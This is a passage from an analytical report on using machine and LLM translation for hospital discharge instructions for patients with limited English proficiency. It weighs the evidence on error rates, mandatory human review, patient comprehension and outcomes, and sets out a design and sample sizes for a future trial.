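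Post-editing weakens this objection because, at the speeds in the 2025 study, the same translators could handle about 2.4 times as many texts. In the New England sample, an increase of that size would raise the share of patients with instructions in their own language from 8 percent to only about 19 percent. It would not help Tigrinya-speaking patients at a hospital with no Tigrinya translator.

Whether to allow unreviewed translations depends on whether they would harm more patients than discharge sheets left in English. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients with LEP, and its translators can review 300 of their discharge sheets. Suppose also that misunderstandings harm 1 percent of patients who get a reviewed translation and 5 percent of those who get only English (both rates are invented).

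| What the other 700 patients get | Harm rate among them | Patients harmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 5% | 38 |
| Unreviewed translation, good language | 2% | 17 |
| Unreviewed translation, poor language | 10% | 73 |

With these numbers, mandatory review results in harm to 21 more patients in the language that is translated well and prevents harm to 35 in the one that is translated poorly. Tests of translation quality can't show how often patients are actually harmed. The comparison should also include any other help patients get. An interpreter's explanation makes an English sheet less dangerous, and the interpreter might also catch a mistake in a translation if the patient reads the instructions back.

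The calculation assumes that review works, but reviewers may miss errors because people who check a computer's output tend to rely on it. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Levy and colleagues in which experts corrected a model's errors but took less initiative. Brewster and colleagues also warn that over-reliance and the mental effort of checking could reduce the benefit of review, but they did not measure how many errors their editors missed.

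Fluent errors are probably the easiest to miss, for editors as well as patients. If 8 percent of drafts contain a serious error and editors catch three-quarters of them, 2 percent of patients will still receive one. Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch, since an editor who has approved 200 clean drafts in a row is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first.

Lopez and colleagues suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unchanged, just as record systems ask doctors to confirm a risky drug combination. Doctors often click through those warnings, and translators may do the same. A better check would be to add a few drafts with known errors to the queue and measure how many of the errors translators catch. The hospital would have to make sure none of those drafts could reach a patient.

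The evidence supports keeping mandatory review for languages such as Somali, Armenian and Haitian Creole, where machine translations have done badly. The case for an exception is stronger for Spanish, although the tests are still too small to rule out rare, dangerous errors. Lopez and colleagues want to keep human review for now, but want the next version of the federal rule to set standards for each language, define acceptable error rates and specify when software may work alone.

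Small hospitals couldn't easily run the tests that such standards would require. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal by Anyaegbuna and colleagues at Stanford for central validation, so that community and rural hospitals could rely on shared results instead of duplicating much of the work. Each hospital would still need to try the software on its own notes.

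Another option would be to give patients a machine translation at discharge, clearly marked as unreviewed, and have a translator check it the next morning. HHS already accepts later review in emergencies, but extending this to routine discharges would probably require new guidance or a change to the rule. The hospital would also need a working phone number for every patient and an interpreter to call with any corrections. Even then, a child could have had two or three wrong doses overnight, so a translator would have to check instructions for high-risk medicines before the patient receives them.

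## Whether patients understand and do better with translated instructions

A patient can take home an accurate translation and still misunderstand it or not act on it. In the few trials of translated or redesigned instructions, patients usually understood them better. There is much less evidence that they took their medicines more reliably or returned to the hospital less often. Hardly any studies have tested LLM translations on patients.

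### Translated and redesigned instructions

*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026), a London study, provides the most direct comparison of translated and English-only paperwork. It recruited healthy volunteers who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti and could read Bengali, and asked them to imagine supporting a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer that the treatment can control but not cure. A doctor and a professional interpreter went through a consent form with them. About half were randomly assigned a form in English only, and the rest got one with a professional Bengali translation alongside the English.

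Afterwards, 27 of the 45 people with the bilingual form (60 percent) understood the aim of treatment, compared with 16 of the 46 with the English form (35 percent). The difference was 25 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 45). Everyone had an interpreter, so the written Bengali seems to have helped beyond the spoken explanation. Some of the gain may have come from interpreters reading out the Bengali terms instead of finding their own. People attended in small groups, and if they influenced one another's answers, the confidence interval is too narrow.

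Khoong and colleagues studied patients at a UCSF hospital. In March 2018 the hospital introduced a standard discharge template in English, and in August it added Spanish and Chinese versions. These had fixed English phrases, such as "Please STOP taking", alongside their translations, and blanks for the clinician to fill in. An automated phone call 72 hours after discharge asked patients whether they had questions about their medicines.

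Among patients who preferred Chinese, the probability of having a question fell by 10.9 percentage points, which closed a 5.6-point gap with English speakers. The 5.6-point fall among patients who preferred Spanish was not statistically significant, but that group had only 197 people. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares results before and after a change while allowing for any existing trend. This method can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital around the same time. The probability also fell by 2.9 points among English speakers, who got the same template without a translation, so perhaps 8 of the 10.9 points came from the translation.

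Patients who already have a medication list in their own language may still benefit from a clearer one. *Improving Medication Understanding Among Latinos Through Illustrated Medication Lists* (2014) describes a randomized trial of 200 Latino patients with diabetes at a Nashville clinic where most staff were bilingual. The comparison group got a handwritten list in their preferred language. The other group got a bilingual card with a picture of each medicine, an icon for its purpose, and a grid showing how much to take each morning, noon, evening and night.

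A week later, patients with the card scored 86.4 out of 100 on a test about their own medicines, compared with 76.4 for the others (adjusted difference 9.9, interval 5.7 to 14.2). Staff had also explained the card and shown these patients a two-minute video, so the card alone may not account for the whole difference. Several researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the card.

Trials of prescription labels had less consistent results. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* includes a test of ConcordantRx, a set of plainer label instructions for patients with LEP. Comprehension was 1.25 times as high with ConcordantRx as with standard instructions (interval 1.06 to 1.48). *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence* (2016) tested another redesigned label on English- and Spanish-speaking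 patients at eight community health centers. According to the review *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels*, 76.9 percent of patients with the new label used their medicines properly, compared with 70.1 percent of the others. The benefit was statistically significant for English speakers but not for Spanish speakers.

### Adherence and return visits

Better understanding did not lead to better adherence in the Nashville trial. Patients rated their own adherence on a scale from 8 (best) to 32 (worst), averaging 10.3 with the card and 9.9 without it. Both groups reported good adherence, which left little room for improvement, and one week is a short time to see any. The redesigned prescription label did not improve adherence overall either.

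Programs that include teaching have had larger effects. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* describes a trial of HELPix, a program for parents giving liquid medicine to a child. It included teach-back, in which parents repeat or demonstrate what they have learned. For daily medicines, 5.4 percent of parents in the program got the dose wrong by more than 20 percent, compared with 47.8 percent of other parents. Non-adherence was 9.3 percent in the program and 38.0 percent among other parents. A translated sheet alone would probably not have effects this large.

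*Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* (Becker, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 19 randomized trials with 3,953 patients. Interventions such as pharmacist counseling were linked to fewer readmissions and better adherence. Interventions that included written handouts did no better than those that didn't, although the trials differed in many other ways. Adherence and readmission don't always improve together. In a Croatian trial of 160 older patients, counseling raised adherence from 54 to 89 percent, but 8 percent of the counseled patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 6 percent of the others.

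These results may not carry over to patients with LEP. Austad, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting a complex health intervention*, report that researchers have tested nearly all hospital discharge programs only on people fluent in English. Among clinical trials more broadly, fewer than 3 percent offer translation and about 19 percent require English proficiency, according to *Beyond words* (2026).

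In *Tools to Improve Discharge Equity (TIDE) Pilot RCT*, Boston Medical Center randomly assigned patients who preferred Spanish, Haitian Creole, Cape Verdean Creole or Vietnamese to its usual discharge process or to a set of extra tools. The tools were a bilingual medication calendar, pictures of warning signs, and an audio recording of the nurse going over the discharge instructions. The trial ended in June 2024, but the investigators do not seem to have published results. Because the tools were tested together, even a clear benefit wouldn't show how much the translated text helped.

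The hospital began a second pilot, *Communication Outreach for Navigation and Needs-based Care Transitions (CONNECT)*, in January 2026. It plans to enroll 60 patients and offer two-thirds of them a follow-up call from a nurse or other health professional and the option of a professional translation of their instructions. Boston Medical Center's *Adapted Hospital Discharge Intervention*, a registry entry for the trial, lists the main outcomes as how many patients complete the study and how many planned calls take place. Patients' understanding is a secondary outcome, and with 60 people across five languages, the trial could detect only a very large effect on it.

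Return visits may be particularly hard to reduce. *Improving Equity of Care for Patients with Limited English Proficiency* (Martinez, Carr and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency department that raised documented interpreter use from 35.7 to 64.5 percent. The share of patients with LEP who came back within 48 hours stayed at about 3.1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent of English-proficient patients. Mass General Brigham attributes higher emergency department use and readmissions among patients who prefer a language other than English to a lack of timely translated materials, but none of these trials establishes so direct a link.

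### Machine translations in readers' hands

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*, Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026) searched the literature and found 19 studies that tested AI translation of health information for patients or the public. Only one involved members of the public in judging the translations, and none involved patients.

The researchers did a fairly quick search, reading only the first ten Google Scholar results for each of nine combinations of search terms, along with 399 results from PubMed, a database of medical research. They finished in September 2025 and included only standardized materials, which leaves out most discharge instructions. They may have missed a study or two, but probably not a substantial body of research with patients. Brewster and colleagues have since had family caregivers rate translations,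 but rating a translation doesn't show whether a caregiver can use it to decide if a child needs to go back to the hospital.

Hibbs and colleagues also had 121 of their volunteers read a booklet about myeloma treatment in Bengali, a week or two before the consent exercise. Each volunteer was randomly assigned a version translated by Google Translate or by a professional translator. An assessor who didn't know which was which found 11 critical errors in the machine translation and one in the professional translation. The machine translation turned a line saying that the medicine helps to kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction to the patient to kill them.

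Readers understood the machine and professional translations about equally badly. Ten of the 61 who read the machine translation (16.4 percent) understood the aim of treatment, as did 9 of the 60 who read the professional one (15.0 percent).

It would be a mistake to conclude that the errors were harmless. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in the professional's favor to 14 in the machine's. So few people understood either version that the errors had little understanding left to damage. One question asked whether it was true or false that the medicines can cure myeloma completely. Only 39 percent of those who read the machine translation and 48 percent of those who read the professional one got it right, although guessing would give about 50 percent. (The researchers counted blank answers as wrong.)

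The booklet's English publisher had written it to an easy-to-read standard, so long words probably weren't the main problem. Some volunteers spoke Sylheti, which people in the UK mostly speak rather than write, and may have found Bengali hard to read. Hibbs and colleagues suggest trying audio and video.

### The 2026 emergency department pilot

*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a study of 65 adults in an emergency department who preferred Spanish and had a median age of 56. In the first phase, 22 patients received their physician's usual discharge instructions. In the second, 43 received the usual instructions plus an immediate translation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used a previously validated prompt, apparently the one Carreras Tartak and her team tested on 100 instructions.

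A Spanish-speaking physician checked each translation within 24 hours, so patients could go home before anyone had reviewed theirs. This is similar to translating now and checking the next morning, except that the reviewer was a physician who may not have been a qualified translator.

The physician flagged a clinically significant error in one of the 43 translations (2.3 percent). Claude had translated "driving" as "conducción", which can also mean the conduction of heat or electricity. If the sentence was a warning not to drive, a patient could have missed it.

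One error in 43 is compatible with a wide range of true error rates. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the rate *p* at which there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one error or none:

(1 − *p*)^43 + 43*p*(1 − *p*)^42 = 0.025

This gives *p* = 0.123. The lower end is 0.0006, the rate at which the chance of seeing any errors would be only 2.5 percent. The true rate could therefore be from about 0.1 to 12.3 percent, or 1 to 123 patients in every 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the single reviewer missed no errors.

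Within eight days of discharge, researchers interviewed 13 of the 22 comparison patients and 30 of the 43 who had received translations. (The abstract gives the response rate for the translation group as 67 percent, but 30 of 43 is 70 percent.) They scored understanding on a four-point scale in seven areas: diagnosis, tests, treatment, prescriptions, medical advice, follow-up with a doctor, and when to return. In the first six, both groups had median scores between 3.5 and 4, with no significant differences. Scores that high leave little room for translations to improve understanding, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

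Patients understood least about when to return. Their median score on this topic was 2 with a translation and 1 without (p = 0.009). The result is plausible because warning signs are easy to forget, and patients can look them up at home only if they can read the sheet. It is still weak evidence, because with seven comparisons and no real differences, there would be about a 6 percent chance of at least one p value this low.

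Because the study wasn't randomized, the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Clinicians who knew about the project might have explained warning signs more carefully in the second phase, or the second group might have had simpler conditions.

The missing interviews could also have affected the result. The researchers didn't interview nine of the comparison patients. If all nine had scored 2 or more on when to return for help, the median for that group would also have been 2. That is an extreme assumption, but patients who don't answer the phone may well differ from those who do. Even with a translation, a typical patient scored only 2 out of 4 on these instructions.

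### Designing an outcome trial

A convincing trial would randomly assign patients to usual care or to usual care plus an LLM translation corrected by a qualified translator. All patients would have an interpreter. For languages in which the software has tested well, such as Spanish, a third group could receive the uncorrected translation immediately and any corrections the next day, if the hospital's lawyers and ethics board agreed. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether waiting for review helps or harms patients.

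Usual care has to mean what patients actually receive, which varies widely between hospitals. Suppose a translation raises a patient's score by 10 points if she would otherwise have had only English. At the New York emergency departments that Jiang and colleagues observed, 55 percent of patients already got documents in their own language, so the average gain would be about 4.5 points. At the New England hospital that Austad and colleagues studied, 8 percent did, so the average gain would be about 9 points. Researchers would need to record which documents each patient in the usual-care group took home, including any that a clinician had translated with Google Translate.

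All study groups should start from the same English text. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports that people understood a letter better after AI had rewritten it, so if an LLM both simplified and translated the instructions, researchers couldn't tell which change had helped.

Randomizing individual patients should be practical, since the record system can print different documents for people in neighboring beds. Alternatively, a stepped-wedge trial switches whole wards to the new system in random order. *Improving In-Person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* used this design in 35 units at the Mayo Clinic, with more units switching every 60 days. The design suits software that a whole ward has to adopt at once, but it usually needs more patients than individual randomization because people on the same ward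 tend to have similar results.

The trial should include Spanish, a language with conflicting test results, such as Chinese, and a low-resource language, such as Haitian Creole, and randomize patients separately within each. About a week after discharge, an interviewer who doesn't know the patient's group would ask her, in her own language, what she is taking, what she has stopped taking and what would make her go back to the hospital. Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, scored patients' answers against their clinicians' answers. If this trial did the same, a patient who didn't mention a warning because her clinician forgot to write it down would be scored as having a gap in understanding.

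For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances within them. For a score, the variance is the standard deviation squared, and for a proportion *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*). In the Nashville trial, the standard deviations of the medication scores were 18.0 and 12.6. To detect a 5-point difference, each group would need 7.85 × (324 + 159) / 25, or about 152 patients. The table compares this number with the numbers needed for outcomes closer to the original health gaps. The size of each improvement is an assumption.

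| Outcome | Source of the starting figure | Assumed improvement | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication understanding, out of 100 | Nashville comparison group | 76.4 to 81.4 | 152 |
| New diabetes pills never collected, or collected only once | Kaiser's Latino patients with LEP | 32.2% to 27.2% | About 1,300 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Medicare patients | 15% to 13% | About 4,700 |
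| Return to the emergency department within 48 hours | Patients with LEP in the study by Martinez and colleagues | 3.1% to 2.6% | About 17,400 |

Understanding is therefore the sensible main outcome for a first trial. The figure of 152 may be too low, because the Nashville comparison patients already had a list in their own language. Scores probably vary more among patients who get only English, and if the standard deviation were 25 in both groups, each group would need about 390 patients. Researchers could collect the other outcomes from pharmacy and hospital records at little extra cost, though only a trial across many hospitals could reliably measure the effect on readmissions.

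Researchers would also have to allow for patients they can't reach. The emergency department pilot interviewed about two-thirds of its patients. At that rate, a study would have to enroll 230 patients per group to complete 152 interviews in each. Two groups would take 460 patients in one language, or about 1,400 across three languages. Few hospitals discharge 460 Haitian Creole speakers in a year, so several hospitals would have to take part.

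The trial should also include patients who read poorly, or it would overstate how much a printed sheet helps. In *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients with LEP navigate the health system. The interviewees described low literacy, unreliable access to technology and worries about privacy, all of which could stop a patient from using a translation that arrives only through an online portal. A paper copy with an optional recording would reach more of these patients.

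Trials can lose far fewer than a third of their participants. The Nashville researchers paid each patient $30, enrolled only people with a regular phone number, and completed follow-up with 197 of 200. But a discharge trial should include people without a regular phone, since they may be the hardest to reach when a translation turns out to be wrong. Interviewers would therefore need to offer home or clinic visits too.
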